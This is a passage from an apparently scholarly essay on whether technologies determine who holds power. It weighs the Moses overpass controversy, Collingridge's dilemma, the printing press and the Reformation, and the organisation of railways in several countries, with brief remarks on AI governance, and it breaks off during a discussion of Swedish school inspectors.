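The best-known story of a design with a political purpose may be wrong. Robert Moses directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner wrote in 1980 that Moses had about 200 overpasses on Long Island built too low for twelve-foot buses, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner took the motive from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. According to Caro, Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who mostly relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach, his showpiece park.

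Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the claim about Moses's intentions rested on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked closely with Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had inferred the motive after measuring a bridge with a yardstick almost half a century after the event. Joerges also pointed out that American parkways, built for pleasure driving, excluded buses and lorries almost everywhere. Higher bridges would therefore have cost a lot without letting any buses through. People without cars could still reach Long Island by rail and ordinary roads, although Moses had blocked a railway branch to the beach itself. The fare might have mattered more than the bridges, since Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping many low-income families away.

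Later measurements partly support the original story. The History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. He had doubted the story, but found that the Southern State bridges were substantially lower and concluded that Shapiro was right. Another historian, Kenneth Jackson, still thinks Caro was wrong, because the landscape architect in charge of the designs told Jackson that the height was due to cost.

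Campanella's measurements make it hard to believe that Moses simply built his bridges to the usual height. They don't show why he built lower, since lower bridges also cost less. Shapiro was in a position to know Moses's motive, but he was recalling decisions from decades earlier. A racist motive therefore seems more plausible than Joerges allowed, but nobody has established it.

A design can exclude people even if nobody intends it to, so the dispute about motive matters less than it might seem. Winner himself gave the example of disabled Americans, whom ordinary buses, buildings and pavements kept out of much of public life. He blamed long neglect more than any plan. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges likewise said that his case did not depend on Moses's intentions. He doubted that any object has power through its material form alone, and looked for that power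 in the people who speak for the object.

Joerges's evidence about the ban on buses suggests how to separate the effect of the bridges from that of the law. While the ban is in force, raising the bridges would not let any buses through. If the ban were lifted, the state would still have to rebuild the bridges or lower the road before buses could pass. Shapiro apparently understood this. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) quotes his remark that legislation can be changed but "You can't change a bridge after it's up". As of 2015, New York still barred commercial vehicles from its parkways, according to Route Fifty's *New York State 'Bridge Strikes' Prompt New Detection Systems*, so nobody had tested how long the bridges alone would have kept buses out.

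The story is therefore poor evidence that a design can exclude people without help from the law, but better evidence that a design can make a law harder to reverse. AI could be used in a similar way. If a government banned its critics from a public service and built the ban into the service's software, a later government could repeal the ban but would still have to find and replace the software. That would be much easier than rebuilding 200 bridges, unless nobody else knew how the software worked.

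### People who had no say

In his 1993 article *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding it Empty*, Winner complained that constructivists showed "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He said they explained why one device was adopted over its rivals, but rarely asked how its adoption affected communities, everyday life or the distribution of power. For example, a study of machine tools that ended when numerical control became standard would leave out most of what mattered to machinists.

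Winner also objected that the method overlooks people who had no voice in the design. Researchers find the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the machine and give it a meaning. This works quite well for cyclists, who wrote letters and joined clubs, but badly for people who didn't know about a design until it was finished or whose opinions nobody wrote down. Their absence may be the most important political fact about the argument, but a researcher who follows only what was recorded will miss it.

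Winner also thought that constructivists' relativism left them unable to criticise the technologies they studied. Aibar (1996) replies in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that this misunderstands how judgement and action are related. Someone can study a dispute without first deciding which side was right, and still condemn the outcome. This seems correct, but it answers only the charge of relativism, because researchers who are free to judge a technology's consequences still have to look for them.

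Some constructivists later studied the people who use technology. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) describes how farm families in the rural United States jacked up their cars and ran belts from the wheels to power washing machines and farm equipment. *How Users and Non-Users Matter* (Oudshoorn and Pinch, 2003) collects studies of what people do with technology and what it does to them, including studies of people who resist it. This work partly answers Winner, and it shows that users can find new purposes for a machine after its basic design has settled. But users can repurpose a car much more easily than they can change who controls the factory that makes it.

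### Why timing matters

Winner thought that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices, until almost none of that freedom remains. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electricity systems, called the resulting resistance to change "momentum". In his account, as a system matures, it shapes society more and is shaped by it less.

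This position falls between determinism and constructivism, and it explains why both can look convincing. Constructivism can look right to someone who studies the early bicycle, because people were still arguing about what a bicycle should be. Someone who tries to change an established power grid finds very little room for choice, which can make determinism look right. But a system that is rigid today was not necessarily inevitable. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) makes this distinction by separating path dependence from technological determinism. In a path-dependent process, the early events could have gone otherwise, but they make later changes increasingly difficult.

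A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage people know too little about its harms to justify controls. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become expensive and slow. David Collingridge described this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

A simple calculation shows when acting early is worthwhile. Let E be the cost of changing a design early and L the cost of changing it late. Let p be the chance that the design turns out to be harmful, and q the chance that an early change would prevent that harm. If society waits, it expects to pay pL. If it acts early, it pays E and still has to make the late change when the early one missed the problem, so it expects to pay E + p(1 − q)L. Acting early is cheaper when:

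pq > E / L

Suppose a late change costs 20 times as much as an early one. Society should then act early if the early change has more than a 5% chance of preventing harm that would otherwise occur. If the chance of harm is 20% and the early change has a 50% chance of preventing it, the combined chance is 10%, so society should act early. If nobody understands the technology well and the early change has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm, the combined chance falls to 2%, so society should wait. Society can therefore act early without being sure of the harm, but it needs a reasonable idea of what would prevent it.

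The calculation assumes that no harm happens before the late change and that a late change is possible. Both assumptions are doubtful when the harm is a loss of political power, because the people who gain power may be able to block the correction. L could then be practically infinite, which would justify acting early even if the chance of harm is fairly small, and spending money to keep L low. Collingridge favoured decisions that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be mistaken. For example, a government could require its suppliers to let it move its data and software to a competitor, even if it had no complaint about the present supplier.

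Rabitz thinks the dilemma is worse between countries. When a technology is new, states are uncertain about its effects and only a few have much capacity to use it, so they struggle to agree on strong rules and adopt declarations and guidelines instead. Agreement gets easier with time, but by then the technology and its institutions are harder to change. In Rabitz's account, states also tend to build on the early guidelines instead of starting again, so the rules become more binding without changing much in substance. Early action can therefore do harm that the formula leaves out, by helping to entrench the wrong rule.

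### How to tell that a system has become rigid

A serious attempt to change a system that failed is better evidence of rigidity than a long period without change, when perhaps nobody tried to change it. If a government with a large majority, enough money and a workable alternative couldn't change who controlled a system, the system would probably be rigid. A failed attempt by a small campaign group would be much weaker evidence.

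A rising cost of change would also be evidence of lock-in, which Rabitz defines partly in these terms. But the cost must be weighed against the benefit. Replacing a country's power stations is very expensive, yet governments do it when they care enough about the result. In the 1970s the American disability movement challenged designs for buses, buildings and pavements that had been standard for decades, and Winner reported in 1980 that a wide range of them were being redesigned. Those designs had considerable momentum, but an organised group with a good case could still change them.

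Another sign of rigidity is a design that outlasts the reason for choosing it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives the example of nuclear reactors. Early military demand favoured a design cooled by ordinary water, and the civilian industry kept it although it was less suitable for civilian use. If a design had survived only because it was best, we would expect it to lose ground once the requirements changed.

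Klinger and colleagues also tried to measure whether AI researchers were pursuing fewer alternative approaches. They sorted a large collection of papers by topic and calculated how varied the topics were. The variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving private companies tended to be less varied and more influential than academic research. It also concentrated on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Deep learning had benefited from graphics chips that manufacturers developed for video games.

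The study is a useful model of how to look for lock-in, but it is easy to read too much into its result. Researchers also abandon alternatives when one method is better, and deep learning has improved a great deal since the study appeared. A narrower range of methods doesn't necessarily favor one kind of government either, since a dictator and an elected parliament could both use deep learning.

Gina Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, argues that AI has political momentum towards centralisation and unaccountable control. Neff accepts that historians largely discount the claim about Moses's motives, but thinks Winner's kind of analysis still applies. Much of her evidence concerns the companies that own the infrastructure and the ways governments and firms have chosen to use AI, such as live facial recognition by the British police. This evidence gives reasons to expect strong resistance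 to change, but it doesn't show that the technology requires the present arrangements. If it did, Neff's proposal to rebuild digital technologies around democratic accountability would make little sense.

The rules about whose orders an AI model follows are physically much easier to change than a bridge. A developer can rewrite them and train its next model to follow the new version, and it can often change the current model's instructions within a day. If the rules became hard to change, the likely cause would be that the people in charge of them refused to change them and had enough power to defeat anyone who tried to force a change. The best evidence that the rules could still be changed would be a case in which a court, legislature or regulator ordered a change those people opposed and the developer made it.

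## Did the printing press decide who gained and lost authority?

Writers on AI often cite the printing press as a technology that redistributed power. 80,000 Hours states that it helped shift power from the Church towards city merchants, and Barnett and colleagues use the failure of Catholic censorship as an example of how little governments can do about such a useful technology. Printing is a better test than most technologies of whether a technology determines who holds power, because printers used much the same machine in duchies, bishoprics, republics and empires, and it barely changed for three and a half centuries. If the press determined who held authority, the clergy should have lost it to merchants wherever presses were common, whatever the local ruler did.

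### The Church as a customer

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and Martin Luther published his attack on indulgences in 1517. Between those dates, printing seems to have served the Catholic Church well. Pettegree (2017), in *Print and the Reformation*, describes the Church as the young industry's most reliable customer. Scholars welcomed the press but bought too few books to sustain it, and most of the first printers went bankrupt. The Church ordered service books, sermons and indulgence certificates, which it gave to people who had made a pious donation. The certificates were the best orders for printers, who could print thousands of these single sheets for one client who paid in cash.

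Printers had no particular loyalty to either side. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig published the confessors' manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther and, in 1518, the first Catholic attack on him. A year later he agreed to send his son to Wittenberg, with some of his best type, to print for Luther.

Luther changed what printers sold. Many of his early works were in German, and about half ran to fewer than eight pages. A printer in another city could reprint one of these short works and have it on sale in two days. Wittenberg's printers published 123 books between 1502 and 1516 and at least 2,721 between 1517 and 1546. Luther wrote a third of the later books.

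### Eisenstein and Johns

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest case that printing transformed European culture. She compared printers with scribes, who added new mistakes each time they copied a text, so that knowledge tended to decay as it spread. Printers could circulate hundreds of near-identical copies at once, and when readers spotted an error, it could be corrected in the next edition. Eisenstein thought that wide circulation, uniformity and preservation together did much to make the Renaissance last, the Reformation spread and modern science accumulate, though she did not consider the press the only agent of change. After the Church burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1415, his movement stayed largely within Bohemia, but by the time the Church condemned Luther, printers in half a dozen cities had copies of his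 writings.

Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press itself did not produce the reliability Eisenstein attributed to print. Early printers pirated each other's books, altered texts and lied about who had made them. Readers had good reason to distrust a printed page until guilds, booksellers and governments worked out ways to vouch for it.

Luther's books fit this argument. Pettegree describes how the artist Lucas Cranach gave Wittenberg's pamphlets a distinctive title page, which printers elsewhere promptly copied, so readers could no longer be sure from a pamphlet's look where it came from. In 1524 Luther started marking authorised editions with a lamb and a rose and warned readers about corrupt ones.

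Eisenstein and Johns debated the issue in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein complained that Johns had concentrated on England in the seventeenth century, long after the change from copying by hand to printing that she wanted to explain. Johns replied that she was asking what print culture was, while he was asking how people had made it. He attributed power to communities of people rather than to a culture.

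Eisenstein's and Johns's accounts of authority are easier to combine than their exchange suggests. Eisenstein argues persuasively that no bishop could recall a text once printers in five cities had set it in type. But readers still had to decide whether to believe a pamphlet and whom to obey afterwards, and Johns explains that better. The historian Paul Dover is more sceptical about the press's importance than either of them. He argued on the History Unplugged Podcast that Europe would have had an information revolution without Gutenberg, because people were writing so much more by hand on newly cheap paper.

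### What distance from Mainz can show

Neither Eisenstein nor Johns could say how much difference a press made to a particular city. The economist Jared Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to measure it. Simply comparing cities with and without a press is misleading, because printers went where bishops and universities would buy books, and cities with bishops were slower to leave the Church. In Rubin's 2012 working paper, which covers 756 European cities, about 30% of those with a press by 1500 were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35% of those without one.

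Rubin therefore needed what economists call an instrument, here a variable that affected whether a city had a press but had no other connection to its religion. He used distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's former assistants and partners kept the method of casting type to themselves, so printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. Rubin first predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance and other characteristics. Doubling the distance lowered that chance by about 13 percentage points. He then compared cities by this predicted chance instead of by whether they really had a press, which should remove the influence of a bishop who bought books.

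| Year | Cities compared | Effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant, without the instrument | Effect with the instrument | Approximate 95% range with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 points | 52.1 points | 33 to 71 |
| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points | 19 to 68 |
| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points | 1 to 56 |

The estimates come from the working paper, and the ranges follow from its standard errors. In the published article, the estimated effect in 1600 is at least 29 points. Rubin argues that the effect declined because early presses helped start the Reformation, but politics, the spread of printing to other cities and the Catholic revival mattered more later.

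These huge effects depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, which nobody can fully check. In support of this assumption, Rubin found no sign that cities nearer Mainz were more likely to have a bishop or to govern themselves, or that they grew faster. He also allowed for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where another reformer, Huldrych Zwingli, preached. But the archbishop of Mainz, Albrecht of Brandenburg, issued the instructions for the indulgence campaign that Luther attacked. If people nearer Mainz resented him more, some of the apparent effect of printing would really be an effect of that resentment. The estimate for 1600 also depends on the statistical method. With a different method, Rubin got a negative effect that he could not distinguish from zero.

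For statistical reasons, Rubin also had to drop every country whose cities all ended up with the same religion, including Italy, Spain, England and the Scandinavian kingdoms. This removes many of the cases that matter most here, such as Venice, which printed more books in the fifteenth century than any other city in Europe and stayed Catholic. The 52-point effect therefore applies to places where the outcome was still open, mostly in the Holy Roman Empire, the several hundred territories and cities that covered Germany and its neighbours.

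The instrument also cannot show whether the Reformation would have happened without printing, because it compares cities that had a press with cities that had none but could still get pamphlets printed elsewhere. A city's official religion is only a rough guide to who was in charge of it.

### Why rival printers mattered

Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold compared cities that already had printing. They drew on all known books and pamphlets from 1454 to 1600, and used the wording of the long titles to classify religious works as Protestant or Catholic. *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), an early draft of the study, reports that this method correctly identified the religion of known authors 86% of the time. Almost 40% of the cities with printers had only one firm. Books were expensive to transport, so a lone printer faced little competition from other cities.

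A town's only printer also had good reason to avoid publishing Luther. City councils were among a printer's best customers, and most of them opposed reform at first. In towns with several firms, usually only one did the council's work, and the others could look for different readers. One Erfurt printer published both Luther and the papal condemnation of him.

The number of printers might depend on how open-minded a city was. To get around this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers shortly before 1517, which tended to break up local price-fixing and let new firms in. The later version, *New media and competition*, uses these deaths to confirm that competition affected what printers published, and that Protestant content was associated with changes in city institutions. Cities where more printers competed when Luther's theses appeared were more likely to adopt the laws of the Reformation.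 In *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015), Dittmar and Seabold add that competition mattered most where city governments had the least independence from feudal lords.

This evidence is more useful than a comparison of cities with and without presses, because it shows the same machine having different effects under different owners. A printer's death could have affected a city in other ways, for instance by removing someone with strong opinions. The religious part of the study also covers only German-speaking cities, where no single ruler could shut every print shop.

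A ruler could hold back the Reformation in his own territory, even where there were many presses. In the 1490s Leipzig's printers produced more editions than those of any other German-speaking city. Its ruler, Duke George of Saxony, banned Luther's works, and in 1524 the printers complained through the city council that they faced ruin because nobody wanted the Catholic books they were still allowed to sell. Leipzig had skilled printers, plenty of presses and demand for Protestant books, but it turned Protestant only in 1539, after George died and his Lutheran brother inherited the duchy.

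### Princes did better than merchants

Most German territories changed religion in the same way, because a ruler decided to. In *Adopting a New Religion* (2012), Davide Cantoni finds that territories farther from Wittenberg were less likely to become Protestant. He attributes this to the risks lords faced. A lord who broke with the Church and the Emperor was safer if a powerful neighbour had already done so. The Church's strength in a territory at the start of the century made no clear difference to whether the territory became Protestant.

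Rulers also took much of the Church's property. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, document how secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from monasteries that closed during the Reformation. They argue that rulers had traditionally given the Church resources in return for its blessing, and could give less once a second church offered the same blessing. In Protestant regions, new building shifted towards palaces and offices, and university graduates increasingly took jobs in administration. Lutheran princes usually supervised the clergy in their territories as well, so authority over village pastors passed from bishops to princes' officials, not to merchants.

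Merchants did gain authority in some places. According to figures Rubin cites, 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation permanently or for a time. In the northern trading cities, prosperous citizens with little say in government used the Reformation against the established elite. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities whose printers published more business manuals grew faster. But merchant families had controlled Nuremberg's council since before Gutenberg, so their power there can't have come from the press.

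Catholic kings could gain authority too. Francis I of France obtained the right to nominate his country's bishops in 1516, a year before Luther's theses. The 80,000 Hours version is therefore about half right. The Church lost authority across much of northern Europe, but rulers who already had armies and tax collectors gained the most.

### Where censorship worked

The Emperor Charles V failed to suppress Luther in Germany, where princes protected Luther and a printer in trouble could move to the next territory. Charles was much more successful in the Low Countries, which he ruled directly, and so was Francis I in France. *The Reformation and the Book* (Pettegree and Hall, 2004) found that the French book trade differed from Germany's in almost every respect. According to Pettegree, printers in France and the Low Countries disguised Luther's works as ordinary devotional books, so well that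 scholars have only recently recognised some of them. By Luther's death in 1546, most of his followers in these countries had fled or conformed.

The Protestants soon recovered. Pedlars carried Calvinist books over the mountains from Geneva, and congregations multiplied in the 1550s and 1560s. But their fate then depended on war. French Protestants shrank to an embattled minority in the south, while the northern Netherlands won independence from Spain. Even there, the citizens who governed the new Dutch Republic paid the Calvinist ministers' salaries but did not let them run the state.

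Protestant governments censored as well. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of legal documents, lists at least 24 ordinances for printers that self-governing imperial cities issued after Basel issued its own in 1553, many with censorship rules. Nearly all these cities had welcomed the Reformation, which had spread through presses that hardly anyone regulated.

England built the most durable system of press control. In 1557 the Catholic Queen Mary chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Hardly anyone else could legally print, and the company could search premises and seize illegal books. The guild got a profitable monopoly, and the Crown got its censorship enforced without paying for it. Two years later the Protestant Queen Elizabeth confirmed the charter, and the same guild began searching for Catholic books. A 1586 decree confined printing almost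 entirely to London, with one press each for Oxford and Cambridge.

This control was never complete, and it collapsed when king and Parliament fell out in the early 1640s. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, and the restored monarchy established it under a new law in 1662. Licensing ended in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew that law. The Commons objected mainly to the company's monopoly and the law's vague, clumsy provisions, and less to censorship itself. Printers soon opened shops in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The law on who could print had changed, but printers were still using wooden hand presses that a printer of 1557 could have operated without instruction.

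### Korea, China and the Ottoman Empire

Printers in East Asia had movable type long before Gutenberg. A Chinese artisan called Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in the 1040s, and the oldest surviving book printed with metal type is a Korean Buddhist work of 1377. In 1403 the Korean king Taejong set up a royal foundry to cast bronze type. His government used it mainly to print small numbers of books for officials and scholars, and the monarchy lasted another five centuries. Korea had movable metal type but lacked the many private firms that sold Luther's pamphlets in Europe.

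China is a harder comparison, but printing there may well have strengthened the existing order. By the late sixteenth century, commercial publishers sold large numbers of novels, almanacs and study guides. They mostly carved each page into a wooden block, which suited a script with thousands of characters. Many of their customers were preparing for the civil service examinations. Cheaper textbooks helped more families compete for office, but the emperor still decided what the examinations tested and whom to appoint. China also had no independent church with a monopoly on doctrine, so a reformer like Luther would have had no obvious institution to challenge.

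In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Constantinople by 1493, and Armenians and Greeks later set up presses too. But no Muslim printed there in Arabic script until İbrahim Müteferrika, who got the sultan's permission in 1727 to print only non-religious books.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), by Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Rubin, argues that Ottoman sultans at first did not permit mass printing in Arabic script because it would have weakened the Muslim scholars who supported them. These scholars persuaded people that the sultan's rule was legitimate, which made it cheaper for him to collect taxes. Their influence depended partly on their control over how knowledge passed from teacher to student, which mass printing threatened. Guns did not threaten the scholars' influence, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. On this account, sultans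 permitted printing in Arabic script once they had other sources of legitimacy.

Histories often mention Ottoman bans on printing in 1485 and 1515, but in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz found no surviving decree and traced the story to later European writers. She thinks historians assumed that any society would want printing unless somebody forbade it. Ottoman readers had a large and respected manuscript trade and may have seen little reason to replace it.

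Schwartz's challenge seriously weakens any account that relies on a ban. The argument about legitimacy could still hold in a weaker form, since sultans might have declined to sponsor printing without prohibiting it, and the exclusion of religious books in 1727 suggests that printing was still a sensitive subject. Either way, the availability of the press did not determine how it was used, since printers worked in Constantinople for more than two centuries before any of them printed in the language of the empire's government.

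### How long the differences lasted

Printers made books much cheaper almost everywhere they could sell to the public. Dittmar and Seabold, in a summary for the LSE, estimate that European book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or about 90% in the first hundred years. They also found that one additional printing firm cut prices in its city by 25%. Authorities that had once needed to watch a few scribes now had to license printers, read manuscripts before publication or tolerate whatever was published. Catholics and Protestants, kings and city councils all faced this choice, which is the strongest part of the determinist case.

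Who won varied, and the differences could last for centuries. In Germany they lasted mainly for legal reasons. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let most rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 guaranteed the religious arrangements that had existed in 1624. A printer's death in 1516 might therefore have helped decide which church a town's people attended two hundred years later, long after the local pamphlet market had stopped mattering.

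Elsewhere the differences lasted until politics changed. England kept its licensing system, with interruptions, for 138 years. Russia kept censorship before publication until the revolution of 1905. By then its printers had the same steam-driven presses as Britain's, and nearly every country had cheap newspapers, but governments still had different rules about who could print what.

Competition between states was probably slow to remove these differences because restricting printing did little to weaken a ruler's army. The Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1683, more than two centuries after Gutenberg, when they still had no press of their own for Turkish or Arabic.

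## Did railways and electricity put the same people in charge everywhere?

Railways and power grids can't be moved, whereas a sixteenth-century printer in trouble could set up again in the next territory. Both are expensive to build but fairly cheap to use, so one large system can usually carry an extra ton of coal or light an extra house for less than several small ones. Industrial states couldn't do without either for long. If technologies that favour central control also centralise politics, the effect should be much easier to see with railways and electricity than with printing.

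Railways and power companies became similar in organisation and equipment, but who controlled them varied by country. By 1930 most of the large ones had central control of traffic or supply, a hierarchy of salaried managers, and equipment that a foreign engineer would have recognised. Their managers answered to shareholders in Chicago, to city politicians in Berlin and to the Communist Party in Moscow.

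### Why trains needed managers

Two trains heading towards each other on a single track will collide unless one of them waits in a siding. If a line runs three trains a day in each direction, and each has to pass all three coming the other way, there are nine meetings a day. With six trains in each direction there are 36, so doubling the traffic quadruples the number of times a mistake can kill people.

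Chandler's argument for hierarchy starts from the need to coordinate trains. *The railroads* (Chandler, 1995), a reprinted chapter of *The Visible Hand*, points out that canal and turnpike companies rarely ran the boats and coaches on their routes. Early railways that used horses could often let other firms run wagons on their rails. Once much faster steam locomotives arrived, a single headquarters had to control every movement, if only to prevent accidents. The need was greatest in the United States, where nearly all lines had just one track.

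On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. In response, the company split the line into divisions and specified who was responsible for each and to whom they reported. Chandler considered this the first modern internal structure in an American business.

*Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) traces the hierarchy to the US Army instead. Under an 1824 law, the Army lent engineers to railway companies, including the Baltimore and Ohio. In 1828 that company's board adopted regulations that William McNeill, an Army captain, had modelled on the Army's own, copying parts of them outright. The company had not yet run any trains, so its directors can't have been reacting to collisions. George Whistler, who designed the Western's reforms after its accidents, had also been an Army engineer.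 The evidence is weaker for Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie, who had no obvious military experience and whose rules only resemble the Army's.

The solution the railways borrowed from the Army may still have been the right one. The Army had to control people and supplies across a continent, and the railways faced a similar difficulty a little later. The Army's example weakens the idea that the locomotive created the chain of command, but if anything it supports the idea that large organisations spread over long distances need one. The accounting historians Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve, whom the article cites, add that many early railways made such easy profits that they didn't need to be efficient to survive. They suspect that managers valued the reporting system mainly as a way to control workers.

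McCallum thought the problem was size. In 1855 he wrote that the superintendent of a fifty-mile line could know every employee and supervise the work in person, so even an imperfect system might work. Small railways were making money, while several of the largest, including his own, were in financial trouble. Every single-track line needed someone to decide which train waited, but only a big company needed several layers of managers. Chandler's argument therefore depends on whether the companies had to be big.

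### Did the companies have to be so big?

In *Alternative Tracks* (1994), the political scientist Gerald Berk argued that regional railways, which served mixed local traffic and carried less debt, could have been a workable basis for the American system. In his account, the national systems won largely because of finance and law. They had borrowed so heavily to expand that they had to fill their trains with long-distance freight at almost any price, and the resulting rate wars bankrupted many of them. Federal judges then kept the bankrupt systems intact, often under people close to the old management, and made creditors accept less than they were owed.

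Debt can make one railway fail and not another, even if both use the same technology. Suppose two railways each earn $10 million a year in revenue and spend $6 million on running trains. The first owes $3.5 million a year in interest and the second owes $1 million. If revenue falls by 10% at both and running costs stay the same, each has $3 million left for interest. The first can't pay its creditors in full, while the second can and still has $2 million left. A judge who rescues the first railway helps it survive the mistake of borrowing too much, which its more cautious competitor didn't make.

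Berk's main example was the Chicago Great Western, which relied on shareholders much more than on mortgage debt and avoided bankruptcy during the depression of the 1890s. But it went bankrupt in 1908, and one company is little evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Two sociologists reached similar conclusions by other routes. According to *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation*, William Roy found that the corporate system was efficient only at creating large systems, and Charles Perrow argued that coordinated regional networks of smaller firms could have done at least as well with less harm to society.

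Smaller firms would have needed to coordinate, which American railroads did with mixed success. Until the mid-1880s each company had its own operating rules. *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* describes how these differences became dangerous once companies began to share tracks and equipment. Officials of the Pennsylvania Railroad then used an existing association, the General Time Convention, to develop common rules. Separate companies could evidently agree on standards without merging, but it took them decades, and one of the largest companies had to lead the effort.

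More recent reforms tested Chandler's claim in a different way. In 1988 Sweden put its tracks and trains under separate organisations. Britain did the same in the 1990s, selling the tracks to a company called Railtrack and letting about 25 others run the passenger trains. In 2000 a cracked rail at Hatfield killed four people, and it emerged that Railtrack had poor knowledge of the condition of its tracks. The company collapsed within two years. So a railway needs one authority over train movements, but it can have many train operators, even if the split went quite badly in Britain. Chandler reported that American managers had tried hauling cars that belonged to merchants and found coordination and charging extremely difficult. Clerks had to do that work by hand, and computers have since made it much easier, which suggests that some of what looked like a requirement of railways came from the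 difficulty of the paperwork.

### The same trains under different governments

Even if every country needed railway hierarchies, countries could still differ in who planned the lines, who paid for them and whom the companies had to obey. The sociologist Frank Dobbin compared the United States, Britain and France in *Forging Industrial Policy* (1994) and *Why the Economy Reflects the Polity* (Dobbin, 2001). The three countries used broadly similar technology but governed it very differently.

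In France, state engineers planned a national rail network that radiated from Paris. Under an 1842 law, the state prepared the ground, and private companies laid the track and ran the trains under close supervision. American towns and states competed to attract railways with loans, subsidies and land, and nobody drew up a national plan. The British Parliament authorised lines one at a time as private promoters proposed them, and the promoters often built competing routes between the same cities.

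Dobbin attributed these differences to political culture. He argued that each country approached industry with the ideas that had already brought it political order. The French believed that order came from a strong central state, the Americans from self-governing communities, and the British from protecting individuals in their own domains.

Reviewers liked the comparison more than the explanation. The political scientist Bernard Silberman (1995) thought the explanation circular, because Dobbin inferred each nation's beliefs from the same policies they were supposed to explain. The economic historian Robert Millward (1995) called Dobbin's book the best on industrial policy he had read for a long time, but he doubted the British case, because a deep national attachment to the individual entrepreneur is hard to reconcile with Britain's later push to nationalise industries. Colin Divall, in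 *Exploring railway conjunctions*, complained that Dobbin neglected how people negotiated policies and how policies failed.

American policy is also hard to explain by lasting national beliefs. State and local governments first subsidised railways, then largely stopped after a series of frauds. Companies spent years cooperating through associations and cartels, and the federal government tried to enforce price competition only towards the end of the century. The blog *Understanding Society* (2008) asks whether a few systematic differences explain the three national histories, or whether those histories resulted from many small, unrelated events. The answer matters more for Dobbin's argument than for technological determinism, because railway technology did not make France plan and America compete, whether the cause was culture or accident.

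Colleen Dunlavy (1994), in *Politics and Industrialization*, found that American state governments in the 1830s and 1840s promoted railways energetically and, having paid for them, regulated them, while the Prussian state mostly left its railways alone. Most people would expect nearly the reverse from a young republic and a monarchy. *Mirror Images* (2008), an article on the same comparison, credits historians who began to study the American states in the 1940s with disproving the myth of laissez-faire in the early railway period.

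Dunlavy's explanation is based on how each state made decisions. Support for railways and opposition to them were similar in both countries, but the Prussian king had promised in 1820 not to take on new state debt without the consent of a national assembly, which did not exist. Large subsidies would have forced him to call one. He finally called one in 1847, partly to get a loan for a railway to the east, and it refused to approve the loan unless he granted it regular meetings. Revolution broke out the following year. The cost of a railway had given the king's critics bargaining power, which would be unexpected if a centralised technology simply strengthened whoever was at the centre.

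Silberman preferred Dunlavy's account to Dobbin's, but asked what she meant by a "liberal" constitution. Britain's was fairly liberal, yet it produced a much narrower range of competing interests than America's. He suggested that the decentralisation of American government might matter more, since a small group can organise to influence a state legislature more easily than a national one.

The two countries later changed places. Prussia began buying up its private railways in 1879 and soon owned nearly all of them, while American railways stayed private, apart from 26 months of federal control during and after the First World War. A historian comparing the two would have called America the interventionist state in 1840 and Prussia in 1900. A comparison at a single date can therefore mislead, but the two systems never settled on the same form of ownership.

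Private ownership also worked differently from country to country. *Divergent Paths, United States and France* (2015) points out that private companies dominated railways in both countries in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. American financial institutions shaped the network through the capital markets, whereas the French state intervened in those markets directly. The article connects this difference to France's high-speed trains and the decline of American railways "to near irrelevance". That phrase is fair for passenger travel between most American cities, but American railways still carry an enormous amount of freight.

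### Did railways strengthen central governments?

Railways could have strengthened central governments, whoever owned the trains, by making it easier for officials to travel. In *Railroads and Reform*, Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall (2022) tested this on Swedish schools. An 1842 law required every parish to provide a school, but allowed poor or reluctant parishes to use ambulatory schools, which had no permanent building. The government wanted permanent schools that taught geography and history as well as the Lutheran catechism. Local taxpayers often preferred ambulatory schools because they were cheaper, and many priests thought the catechism was enough.

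From 1861 the government sent school inspectors. They had little formal power at first, but they could report a bad school to Stockholm, and people seem to have feared them. A stationmaster's son remembered that as soon as the inspector left the station, his father would run to the telephone to warn the schools.

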